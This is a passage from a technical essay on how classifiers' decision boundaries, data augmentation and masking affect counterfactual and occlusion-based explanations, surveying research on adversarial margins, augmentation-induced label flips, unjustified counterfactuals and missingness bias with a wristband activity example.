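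The margins in the uninformative directions are large but finite, even for the linear model. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a model that takes one training step from zero weights. Let the informative value be ε for one class and −ε for the other. Each of the N examples pushes the informative weight the same way, so it reaches Nε. In each uninformative direction, the pushes are random and mostly cancel, so the weight is typically about σ√N. The ratio of the uninformative weight to the informative one is therefore σ/(ε√N), which shrinks with more data but never reaches zero. The deep network's ratio of margins was a third of the linear model's, so it was more sensitive to uninformative noise.

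#### Frequencies in real images

Nobody knows in advance which features separate the classes in real photographs, so the researchers measured margins in frequency bands, from low to high. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), margins were more even across frequencies.

To test whether this pattern came from the data or from the networks' design, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every training picture and trained new networks. The swapped pictures look like noise to a person, but ResNet-50 still reached 68 percent accuracy on swapped ImageNet, compared with 76 percent on the original. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image. This is strong evidence that the data largely determine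 where the small margins lie. CIFAR-10 gave little evidence either way because its margins were already fairly even.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers instead removed the high frequencies from the training pictures. A DenseNet-121 network trained on the filtered pictures had large margins at high frequencies, and so did a network trained first on ordinary pictures and then briefly on filtered ones. The small margins therefore depended on high-frequency information in the training data, and further training without that information removed them.

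The accuracy figures from this experiment matter for explanation too.

| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary pictures | Trained on ordinary, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% |

Removing high frequencies from the test pictures lowered the ordinary DenseNet-121's score by about 66 points, yet a network trained without them did almost as well as the original. The ordinary network thus depended on high frequencies that were barely needed for the task. The size of the drop also varied greatly among networks trained on the same pictures.

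A classifier can have a large margin along a feature that is useful for the task. A ResNet-18 trained only on the high frequencies of MNIST digits classified 98.7 percent of them correctly, so those frequencies contain nearly all the necessary information. The same architecture trained on ordinary digits classified only 15.7 percent of the high-frequency versions correctly. The low frequencies had been enough to classify the ordinary digits, and the network had not learned to use the high ones.

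### Later support and counterexamples

Other work supports the view that the data affects which frequencies can change a network's decision. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues removed 90 percent of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training. Accuracy fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10 but by about 35 percent on ImageNet. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were also easier to fool at high frequencies, while ImageNet networks were most sensitive at low to middle ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the frequencies of label-changing perturbations depend on both the dataset and the model's bias toward certain frequencies.

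The claim that networks create boundaries *only* along informative features is harder to defend. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that small changes can flip the label even along directions in which the training data do not vary. Such directions cannot contain a feature of the data.

Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training examples, so if every example is zero in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. These weights still affect the output when the input changes in that direction. Starting with smaller weights reduces this effect, as does L2 regularization, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

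This seems to conflict with the low-pass experiment, where margins at high frequencies were large even though the training pictures had no high frequencies. A likely explanation is that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained those networks with weight decay, which has the same shrinking effect. The theorem covers only simple two-layer networks, although Melamed and colleagues saw similar behavior in deeper ones.

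Margins, the distances from inputs to the decision boundary, predict test accuracy better when measured along the directions in which the training data varies most than when measured in any direction. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, compared average margins with test accuracy across eight groups of image networks. The average rank correlation was 0.24 when margins could be measured in any direction and 0.66 when they were restricted to the three to eight directions with the most variation. In one group examined closely, margins were much smaller along directions with less variation, so the nearest boundary was often in a direction that mattered little for the task. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also found that margins were most informative along the directions with the most variation.

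Researchers disagree about what the smallest label-changing perturbations represent. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to patterns that predict the class but are fragile and meaningless to people. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) argues instead that the boundary lies very close to the region containing the training images, so tiny changes can cross it without resembling the other class.

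Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that both kinds exist. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also affected the copies. If it did not, they called it an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to that network. Bugs made up a sizable share of the very small perturbations, while larger perturbations mostly used patterns that the copies had also learned.

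Ordinary augmentation exposed many of the bugs. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made perturbations that did not transfer to the copies, then applied the random crops, rotations and color changes they had used in training. About 86 percent of these pictures returned to their original label, while 95 percent of the pictures with standard perturbations kept the wrong label.

A bug is a real property of the model, since the label depends on the changed pixels, but it is poor evidence that the model learned a feature. If a small change flips a prediction, repeating the test on copies of the model trained from other starting weights can help distinguish a bug from a feature.

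### Why random directions hide the difference

In the artificial data, the network's margin was 102.0 in three uninformative directions but 27.90 in three directions drawn at random from the whole space. The margin was smaller in the random directions because each contained a small part of the one informative direction. By the rule from Fawzi and colleagues, the margin in three random directions out of 100 should be about √(100/3), or 5.8, times the overall margin. That gives 14, which is close to the 12.08 measured for logistic regression but about half the network's 27.90.

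Any random choice of directions would contain a similar share of the informative direction and give a similar margin. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their MNIST and CIFAR-10 measurements with random directions instead of frequency bands, the margins no longer differed much.

This is another reason to test for road vibration by removing its frequency band instead of adding white noise, ideally with an equally large change in another band for comparison. Blanking 100 readings scattered at random across the window has the same weakness as white noise, because it removes a little of every step and arm swing, whereas blanking 100 readings in a row removes one second of movement.

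Suitable directions are difficult to find without knowing the features beforehand, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note. Equal margins in every band can mean that the network uses all the bands, as it seems to on CIFAR-10, or that the bands do not match its features. The margins alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the low-pass training experiment was necessary.

### Single readings that changed a prediction

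The narrowest possible mask changes a single reading. In a linear model, changing reading j, which has weight wⱼ, by Δ flips a "walking" label if wⱼΔ is negative and larger in size than the window's score. This requires a large weight, a large change or a window that is already near the boundary.

Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, tried such edits on recordings of engine noise, each 500 readings long. A small convolutional network classified the recordings as normal or abnormal with 89 percent accuracy. The researchers built a tool for dragging individual readings up or down and seeing the new prediction. They report that changing single readings could flip the prediction "in many cases", and suspect that the network had memorized certain patterns.

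However, when two signal-processing engineers used the tool to move single readings that an explanation method had marked as highly relevant, the prediction did not change. It flipped only when they lowered a whole region around one of those readings. In another example, the researchers took edits that had flipped the small network's prediction and repeated them on a larger network with about 93 percent accuracy. The larger network's prediction stayed the same, but changing a different part of the recording flipped it.

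Schlegel and colleagues show that changing one reading out of 500 can be enough to flip a prediction. Their results do not show whether the network gave that reading unusual weight or the recording was already close to the decision boundary. They do not report how often changing a single reading caused a flip, how far they moved those readings, or how close the recordings were to the boundary. The recordings they studied were also misclassified, and may lie closer to the boundary than most.

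## How nearby training examples decide the label of a variant

The training examples largely determine where the decision boundary lies, and therefore how far an input must move before its label flips. Huang and colleagues use this to explain the flips in their framework. Training on variants shifts the boundary so that later variants usually keep the label of the original window. But when a variant lands among windows of another class, its label may change "due to a higher sample density from other categories". They illustrate this claim with a sketch of triangles and circles but do not test it, though for an ideal classifier it follows from Bayes' rule.

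### Why the larger group wins

Let πₖ be the share of training examples that belong to class k, and let pₖ(x) be the density of that class at x, meaning how closely its examples cluster there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example at x belongs to class k:

P(k | x) = πₖpₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(x).

The denominator is the same for every class, so a classifier that makes as few errors as possible picks the class with the largest product πₖpₖ(x).

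The product πₖpₖ(x) can be estimated by counting nearby training examples. Suppose a training set has N examples, nₖ of them in class k, and mₖ of those lie in a small region of volume V around x. Then πₖ is nₖ/N and pₖ(x) is about mₖ/(nₖV), so their product is about mₖ/(NV). Since N and V are the same for every class, the class with the most examples in the region has the largest estimated product.

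Variants added during training count as examples too. If engineers add aₖ variants of class k, and these have density qₖ, the ideal classifier for the enlarged training set picks the class with the largest value of

nₖpₖ(x) + aₖqₖ(x).

Suppose the wristband's training set has 2,000 windows each of walking, standing and cycling. In some walking windows the wearer takes only a few steps, and blanking those steps produces a variant with readings much like those of a person standing still. The region around such a variant contains 200 real standing windows and no real walking or cycling windows.

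| Blanked walking windows added in training | Share standing | Share walking | Ideal label in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | standing |
| 40 | 83% | 17% | standing |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 400 | 33% | 67% | walking |

Blanking the steps flips the label to "standing" when 40 windows are added, but the label stays "walking" when 400 are added. With 400, the ideal classifier also misclassifies all 200 real standing windows in the region, which make up a tenth of the standing class.

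The blanked variant is identical in every row, with the same steps missing. Whether its label flips depends on how many similar variants the engineers added to the training data. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, those steps would therefore be critical in the second row and irrelevant in the last.

Variants made from the other classes also affect the label. If the engineers also blanked standing windows, and 400 of those variants fell in the region, standing would again be the majority there, by 600 to 400.

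### How many augmented samples are too many

Huang and colleagues' second condition for valid use, which limits similar augmented samples to the average class size, is meant to prevent this kind of misreading. The formula shows when that limit is right. Real examples of class j keep their label at x, if no variants of class j are nearby, as long as

nⱼpⱼ(x) > nₖpₖ(x) + aₖqₖ(x).

Suppose the variants of class k have the same distribution as the real examples of class j, so that qₖ = pⱼ, and no real examples of class k lie among them. The condition then reduces to nⱼ > aₖ. If all classes are the same size, nⱼ is the average class size, and the inequality is Huang and colleagues' limit.

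The limit fails when the variants are more concentrated than the class they resemble. In the wristband example, it would allow 2,000 blanked walking windows, but 201 are enough to outnumber the standing windows in the region, because only a tenth of the standing windows are there. It also fails when classes differ in size. If the average class has 1,000 examples and a rare one has 100, then 500 variants that resemble the rare class satisfy the limit but outnumber the whole class. Conversely, 5,000 variants in a region that no other class occupies exceed the limit without reducing the ideal classifier's accuracy. A better check would compare the number of variants in a region with the number of real examples from other classes there.

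It is also unclear whether the published experiments met the condition. If each round of training applied 20 transformations to the whole training set, every transformation produced one variant of each window. A single transformation would then reach the limit for a class of average size, and two similar ones would exceed it.

### Cars that crowd out wheels

Something similar to the wristband example happens on ImageNet. Most image classifiers train on random crops, which in the standard setting can cover as little as 8 percent of a picture. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that a network trained this way learns to label pictures of the separate class "wheel" as "car".

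An earlier attempt to repair such damage turned off random cropping for the harmed classes, such as "wheel". By the counting argument, this should make the damage worse, because it removes the variants of "wheel" from the contested region and leaves those of "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

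| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 overpredicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Turning off cropping for the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by another 11 points, while adjusting it for the classes they compete with recovered more than two points with almost no loss elsewhere. Both results fit the counting argument, although the experiment measured accuracy and not density. Class size seems to matter too. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training pictures than the rest, 21 percent were among the most harmed.

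Part of the reported accuracy loss comes from the labels, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects or fit two near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human annotators considered correct, the average accuracy loss in the 50 most harmed classes shrank from 5 percent to 1 percent. Some real confusions remained, including between unrelated classes such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

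### How closely real networks follow the count

A trained network matches the ideal only under strict conditions. For its own theory, *Dynamics to decision* requires that the network can represent the true class probabilities, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the training distribution has positive density at the point in question. Far from all training data, the last condition fails and the count cannot determine the label.

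#### Networks that ignore the weights

Density does not seem to decide everything, because counting one class's training examples many times over can have little lasting effect on predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on a network that sorted small photographs into cats and dogs. They shrank one class's contribution to the training loss by factors of up to 256, which gave the other class up to 256 times as much relative weight. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded, and after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of pictures that the network called dogs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading.

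A photograph of a cat is never also a photograph of a dog, so one could argue that even an ideal classifier should ignore the weights. To address this, Byrd and Lipton gave 5 percent of the training pictures the wrong label. A cat picture then had a 5 percent chance of being labeled "dog", so if dog labels were weighted more than 19 times as heavily as cat labels, an ideal classifier should call every picture a dog (0.05 × 19 = 0.95). The weights still had little effect.

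This is probably because a flexible network can fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones. Once it has, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the remaining loss. For linear models, other researchers had proved that training then moves toward the boundary with the largest gap to the nearest examples on each side. The positions of those examples determine the boundary, no matter how many others lie farther away. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the same may hold for deep networks.

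The number of examples did matter in one of their experiments. When they removed pictures of one class instead of changing its weight, the network assigned more pictures to the larger class, and reweighting did not correct this. Removing examples also removes the points they occupied in the input space. Training on blanked windows is more like this case, because each variant adds a new point instead of adding weight to an existing one.

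#### Networks that reproduce the proportions

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to tell animals from objects after labeling 30 percent of the cats as objects. An ideal classifier would call every cat an animal, because most of the training cats had that label. The network, trained until it fitted every example, instead reproduced the proportions in its training data, calling roughly 30 percent of new cats objects. Its labels for other animals were largely unaffected.

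If the wristband model behaved this way, adding 40 blanked walking windows would flip about 83 percent of similar variants to "standing" and leave the other 17 percent as "walking", even though nothing important distinguished the two groups. Which variants flipped would depend on the particular examples in the training set. Nakkiran and Bansal report preliminary evidence for this. When they retrained on fresh samples, the label of a single picture varied in about the same proportions as the noisy labels.

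A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example does the same thing, and Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture for that method under mild assumptions. The behavior requires a network that can recognize the group. A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not confine its errors to cats.

Voting among several networks, early stopping and regularization all bring predictions closer to the majority rule. Huang and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out data no longer improved, so their models may follow the local majority better than fully fitted ones. Repeating the test on retrained models, as with adversarial bugs, can show whether a particular flip reflects the majority or a chance neighbor.

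### Measuring distance and support together

The count depends on which examples are close to each other, and for a network, closeness depends on its internal features rather than on raw pixels or readings. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, therefore measured both the boundary and the neighboring examples in feature space. They used frozen pretrained encoders, networks that turn an input into a feature vector z, and trained only a linear classifier, the head, on top of each one.

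Their first measure is the approximate distance to the decision boundary,

d(z) ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖,

where g is the difference between the two highest logits and ∇g is its gradient. For a linear head this is the margin formula from the previous section. The second measure is local support, the distance from z to the 20th nearest training example of the target class. A smaller distance means stronger support.

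The nearby training examples that support a variant's new label have to come from the target class, because a variant can lie in a crowded region and still have no neighbors with that label. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) makes this point about counterfactuals in general, since a region of high overall density may belong to the original class. For example, the model might classify a blanked walking window as "standing" even though it lies among thousands of walking windows.

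#### The search and its three outcomes

Gemou and colleagues used a standard search to test how easily each input's label flips. The search targets the class with the second-highest score. Each step moves the feature vector in the direction that raises the target's logit fastest, staying within a fixed radius of the starting point. The search stops when the label changes or it reaches the step limit.

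There are three outcomes. In a supported flip, the label changes and the final point lies close enough to training examples of the target class. In an unsupported flip, the label changes but few such examples are nearby. In the third, the label does not change within the limits.

The experiments used drawings of simple shapes, handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays, film reviews (IMDb) and film posters with plot summaries (MM-IMDb). For each dataset, the table compares the two encoders with the most similar accuracy.

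| Data | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Gap in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 and ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
| IMDb | BERT and RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| MM-IMDb | CLIP and SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

Two models can be almost equally accurate on handwritten digits even though the same search flips one model's predictions 65 percentage points more often than the other's. Matching the encoders by loss instead of accuracy gave a similar result.

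The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the search used the same radius for every encoder on a given dataset. Encoders can produce feature vectors of very different lengths, so the same radius may be a much larger change for one encoder than for another. Gemou and colleagues found that their ranking of models was broadly stable under other search settings, but changing the radius or step size affected it more than changing the optimizer did.

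#### Retraining only the last layer

Comparing different heads on the same encoder avoids the problem of scale. Gemou and colleagues retrained each head several times from different random starting weights, keeping the data and all other settings fixed. On film reviews encoded by BERT, accuracy was the same to the nearest point, but the flip rate varied by 33 points. On film posters and summaries encoded by ViT and RoBERTa together, accuracy varied by 2 points and the flip rate by 59. The flip rate varied much less in other cases, such as chest X-rays encoded by ViT, where it varied by 6 points.

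This variation is surprising because training a linear head with a standard loss has no separate local optima. With enough training, every starting point should lead to essentially the same boundary. These heads trained for at most 100 passes and stopped early when accuracy on held-out data no longer improved, so their final weights probably still depended partly on the random starting weights. Longer training might remove much of the variation, but stopping early is also ordinary practice.

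Regularization had a more systematic effect. Changing its strength moved the decision boundary closer to or farther from the examples on average. The flip rate fell as this distance grew, while accuracy barely changed. A routine update can therefore change an explanation based on flips without affecting accuracy.

#### What support adds

Gemou and colleagues then predicted the outcome of the search for new examples. Boundary distance was a much better predictor than the model's accuracy or loss, and adding support improved the predictions further. The results were similar whether they measured support with the 5th, 10th or 50th nearest neighbor.

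The design almost guarantees that boundary distance predicts whether the search succeeds. With a linear head, the direction that raises the target's logit fastest is the same everywhere, so the search follows a straight line and succeeds if it reaches the boundary before hitting the radius or step limit. The search doesn't use nearby training examples, so support can improve the prediction only by correlating with something boundary distance misses, such as the angle at which the line meets the boundary.

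Support matters more for judging where a flip ends. Even there, the share of supported flips tracked the share of all flips almost exactly, so it added little to a plain count of flips for ranking these models. Chest X-rays had fewer supported flips and more failed searches.

In a final demonstration, Gemou and colleagues added a term to the search that pulled the feature vector toward examples of the target class. For a handwritten 8, the original search failed to reach "3" and ended at a distance of 11.32 from the nearest examples of "3". The new search reached "3" and ended at a distance of 6.06. It also adapted the step size and the radius to the data, so the added term may not account for all of the improvement.

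These results have limits that matter for the wristband. Gemou and colleagues studied only linear heads on frozen encoders, whereas most activity-recognition networks learn all their layers together. Their search also changed the feature vectors directly, so it may end at a vector that no real photograph, review or recording produces. Blanking always produces an actual input, but nobody controls where in feature space that input lands.

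### Flips with no path to a real example

Distance to the nearest training examples is one way to judge whether the data support a flip. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes another, which calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of its new class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a connected region of the new class that contains no such example.

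In one example, the points form two crescent-shaped groups, one red and one blue. A small random forest classified 98 percent of new points correctly, but it labeled a square inside the blue area red even though there was no red training example there. Someone explaining a nearby blue point could move it into that square and report that its label flipped to red.

Their test estimates how common such pockets are around an input x:

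1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. Its distance from x sets the radius of a ball around x.
2. Draw many random points in the ball, classify them and keep those that share the training example's label.
3. Link kept points that are less than a small distance ε apart. Every point with a chain of links to the training example is justified.
4. For the remaining groups, extend the search outward in layers, toward more distant training examples of the class. A group that stops growing without reaching one is unjustified.

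| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | see below |
| Crescents, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The paper gives the missing figure as 0.05 percent. This is probably the fraction 0.05, or 5 percent, because in a second experiment more than a quarter of the points were unjustified for some iris flowers.

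That second experiment ran three published counterfactual methods on inputs with at least this level of risk. Between 0 and 37 percent of their counterfactuals were unjustified. The rates were highest on the iris data and only 2 to 6 percent on the recidivism data. So pockets were common around the inputs, but the methods often avoided them. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods that look for a confident prediction, not just the nearest change of label, produce counterfactuals farther from the boundary and avoid more of the pockets.

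#### Why a path is not enough

Some models have no unjustified counterfactuals by design. Two-class logistic regression divides the space with a single flat boundary, so all points on the same side are connected. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has none either, because every point on the straight line to that example has the same nearest neighbor. However, the nearest-neighbor classifier memorizes every mislabeled example, and logistic regression gives confident answers arbitrarily far from its training data.

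The companion paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats proximity as a separate requirement. Its proximity score is the distance from a counterfactual to its nearest correctly classified training example, divided by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbor in the class. For one iris flower, one method's counterfactual scored 0.82, about as close as real flowers are to each other, while another method's scored 12.98.

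Proximity is probably the more useful requirement for deep networks. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of images that an ImageNet network had given the same label and looked for a path between them along which the label stayed the same. They found one for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. They also found one whenever the second image was a photograph or random noise altered just enough to receive the label. If other networks are similar, almost every flip in a deep network is justified in Laugel and colleagues' sense, however little the variant resembles its new class. Laugel and colleagues' sampling test would also be impractical for a wristband window, because no feasible number of random points could fill a ball in 3,000 dimensions.

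### Bad explanation or bad guide to the data

Laugel and colleagues consider unjustified counterfactuals undesirable as explanations. They imagine a physician using a diagnostic tool whose explanation is a case unlike any real patient, and call such an explanation useless and possibly dangerous. But the tool would change its answer for that imaginary patient, so the counterfactual describes the model correctly, even though it is misleading about medicine.

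*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) defends this distinction. Its method is designed to produce plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned plausible patterns. The counterfactuals for one group of simple networks remained implausible, and the paper interprets this as faithfully showing what those networks had learned. Filtering out every implausible result would have made the networks look better than they were. Whether to filter therefore depends on the purpose, as does the choice Chen and colleagues describe between being true to the model and true to the data.

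When a variant resembles no training examples, a change in its label is weaker evidence of reliance than this defense suggests. The change shows how the model treats that one variant, but not necessarily that the model relies on the blanked second in ordinary recordings. That conclusion requires assuming that the model processes the variant much as it processes the original, which is less safe when no similar training examples constrained its answer.

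A flip that does little to explain the original decision can still matter for another purpose. Suppose blanking the fifth second of a recording changes the model's label from "walking" to "standing", and the training set has no "standing" windows near the variant. A manufacturer whose wristbands sometimes lose a second of data needs to know about this flip, because customers' devices will produce such windows. A wearer who asks why the model labeled an undamaged recording "walking" learns much less from it.

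## Flips caused by inputs unlike the training data

When a blanked recording has no close neighbors in any class, its label depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data, and that extrapolation can favor one class.

In a network with a linear final layer, the score of class k is wₖ·z + bₖ, where z is the feature vector. Suppose blanking shifts this vector by a distance t in a direction v. The score becomes

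wₖ·z + bₖ + t(wₖ·v).

When t is large, the last term outweighs the others, and the class with the largest wₖ·v gets the highest score regardless of the original input. For example, suppose a brain scan scores 3 for "tumor" and 1 for "healthy", and each unit of shift adds 0.5 to the "tumor" score and 1.5 to the "healthy" score. The scores tie at t = 2, and by t = 4 "healthy" scores 7 and "tumor" scores 5. If a mask shifts many scans in a similar direction, it will push them all toward "healthy".

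Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labeled "tumor". When they blacked out regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, the label became "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. An explanation based on this flip would treat the blacked-out regions as evidence for the tumor. Across many scans, masking skewed the predictions toward "healthy", even when the researchers didn't mask the central patches, where a tumor was most likely to be.

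The regions were irrelevant to a doctor, but the model may still have relied on some of them. The skew across many inputs is measurable and more informative than a single flip.

### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias, the shift in predictions that comes from the blanking itself, by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If pₖ is the share of masked inputs that receive label k, and qₖ is the share of clean inputs that do, the bias is

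D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two sets of shares are the same.

Suppose a model labels half of 1,000 clean scans "tumor" and half "healthy". After masking, it labels 200 "tumor" and 800 "healthy". Then

D = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193.

The measure D misses flips that cancel out. If masking changed 150 labels from "tumor" to "healthy" and 150 from "healthy" to "tumor", 30 percent of the labels would change but D would be zero.

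A sensible response can also count as bias under this measure. Suppose 60 percent of scans are healthy and the mask covers everything. The best guess is then "healthy" every time, which gives D = ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. The ideal class scores would still be 0.6 and 0.4, matching the class shares for the unmasked scans, so the divergence comes from counting only the top label. A low D is a reasonable goal when the mask leaves most of the evidence visible, but less so when it covers nearly everything.

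### Crossword puzzles in place of flatworms

The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. The ResNet needs a complete grid of pixels, so they painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so they could leave out the tokens for the removed patches.

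In one example, the ResNet labeled a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer labeled it "flatworm" or "sea slug". This is clearer evidence of missingness bias than the brain scan, because a crossword looks like the grid of black squares rather than the flatworm.

The same pattern appeared across the collection. When half of each picture was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. Jain and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, H. If a model's clean predictions are evenly spread over K classes, qₖ is 1/K and the divergence becomes D = ln K − H, so D rises as entropy falls.

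The ResNet's labels also flipped quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. By the time they had removed a quarter of the image, the new labels were largely unrelated in meaning to the old ones.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped the tokens.

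#### What the bias does to explanations

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight masking colors and compared the patches ranked highest under each. For the ResNet, rankings from different colors agreed little more than random rankings would. The transformer's explanations did not depend on the color, because its patches were removed by dropping their tokens, which requires no masking color.

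They also tested the rankings by blacking out the top patches and counting flips. For the ResNet, its own LIME ranking caused flips at about the same rate as a ranking from a different network and a random one, because blacking out almost any set of patches changed the label. The test therefore couldn't be used to tell a good explanation from a useless one. For the transformer, its own LIME ranking caused the most flips, and the random ranking caused very few.

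In another experiment, they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still recognized the other objects. The ResNet's predictions for those objects changed more often than the transformer's. Some of these changes may reflect real reliance on the people removed, since a model may use a person's raised arm to recognize a tennis racket.

Convolutional networks cannot drop tokens, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a similar fix called layer masking. It applies the mask to the network's intermediate results as well as the input, so that the network processes only the visible part, and it greatly reduces missingness bias. They also found that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. If someone removes a dog by cutting along its outline, the hole is still shaped like a dog, so the network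 may still predict "dog", and the removed pixels may seem not to have mattered to the prediction.

### Filling the gap with something more natural

Other repairs change only what fills the gap. They work with any model, but each filling adds information of its own.

The average color of the data is the simplest alternative to black and is less extreme, but a uniform gray square is still rare in photographs. Jain and colleagues found that the average color, a random color for each picture, and a random color for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. In the medical tests by Sridhar and colleagues, using the average color instead of black lowered D from 0.170 to 0.097 on chest X-rays but raised it from 0.187 to 0.420 on slides of breast tissue.

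Blurring reduced the ResNet's bias more than these colors did, but did not eliminate it. Blurring also leaves part of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in pictures they had blurred completely. If the label stays the same after a region is blurred, the model may not need that region, or the blurred version may still contain enough of what the model uses.

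A third approach fills the gap many times and averages the scores. For the wristband, this could mean replacing second five of a walking window with the same second from 100 other recordings. If every score is close to zero or one, and 80 of the variants come out as "walking", the average score for walking is about 0.8. No single odd filling decides the result, but the choice of recordings matters:

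- Seconds from any recording remove the step but create impossible sequences, such as a walking arm that suddenly holds a handlebar.
- Seconds from recordings that match the visible part avoid this, but most of them contain another step. The label may then stay the same even though the model relies on steps.

In the terms of Chen and colleagues, the second choice is true to the data and not to the model.

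Generated infill uses a second model to fill the masked region with one realistic replacement. This makes the same problem worse, because the explanation now depends on two models. A generator trained mainly on healthy brains might put healthy tissue in the gap, adding evidence for "healthy". One that continues the edge of a visible tumor might restore the evidence that the mask was supposed to remove. Sridhar and colleagues also note that such methods are often complex and can add artifacts.

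### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, leaves both the model and the masked input alone and corrects the model's logits. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected list is

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is an m by m matrix for m classes and b holds one offset per class. This kind of correction is called affine. It can rescale each logit, mix logits together and raise or lower a whole class. The brain-scan data has four classes (three kinds of tumor and "no tumor"), so the correction has only 4² + 4 = 20 numbers to fit.

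The training data consists of pairs of a clean input x and a masked version x′. The target is the label that the original model gave to x, and W and b minimize

L = average of −ln softmax(R(f(x′)))_c,

where f(x′) is the list of logits for the masked input, c is the clean label, and softmax is the final step that turns logits into class scores. The method needs no true labels. The loss is convex in W and b, so it has no inferior local minimum in which training could get stuck. In a test of different training-set sizes, every run took at most five seconds.

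Missingness bias varies with the amount of masking, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level, as in ReCalX. With many classes, the correction matrix becomes large and can overfit. It would have about a million entries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they suggest adjusting each class separately instead.

#### Tests on images, text and tables

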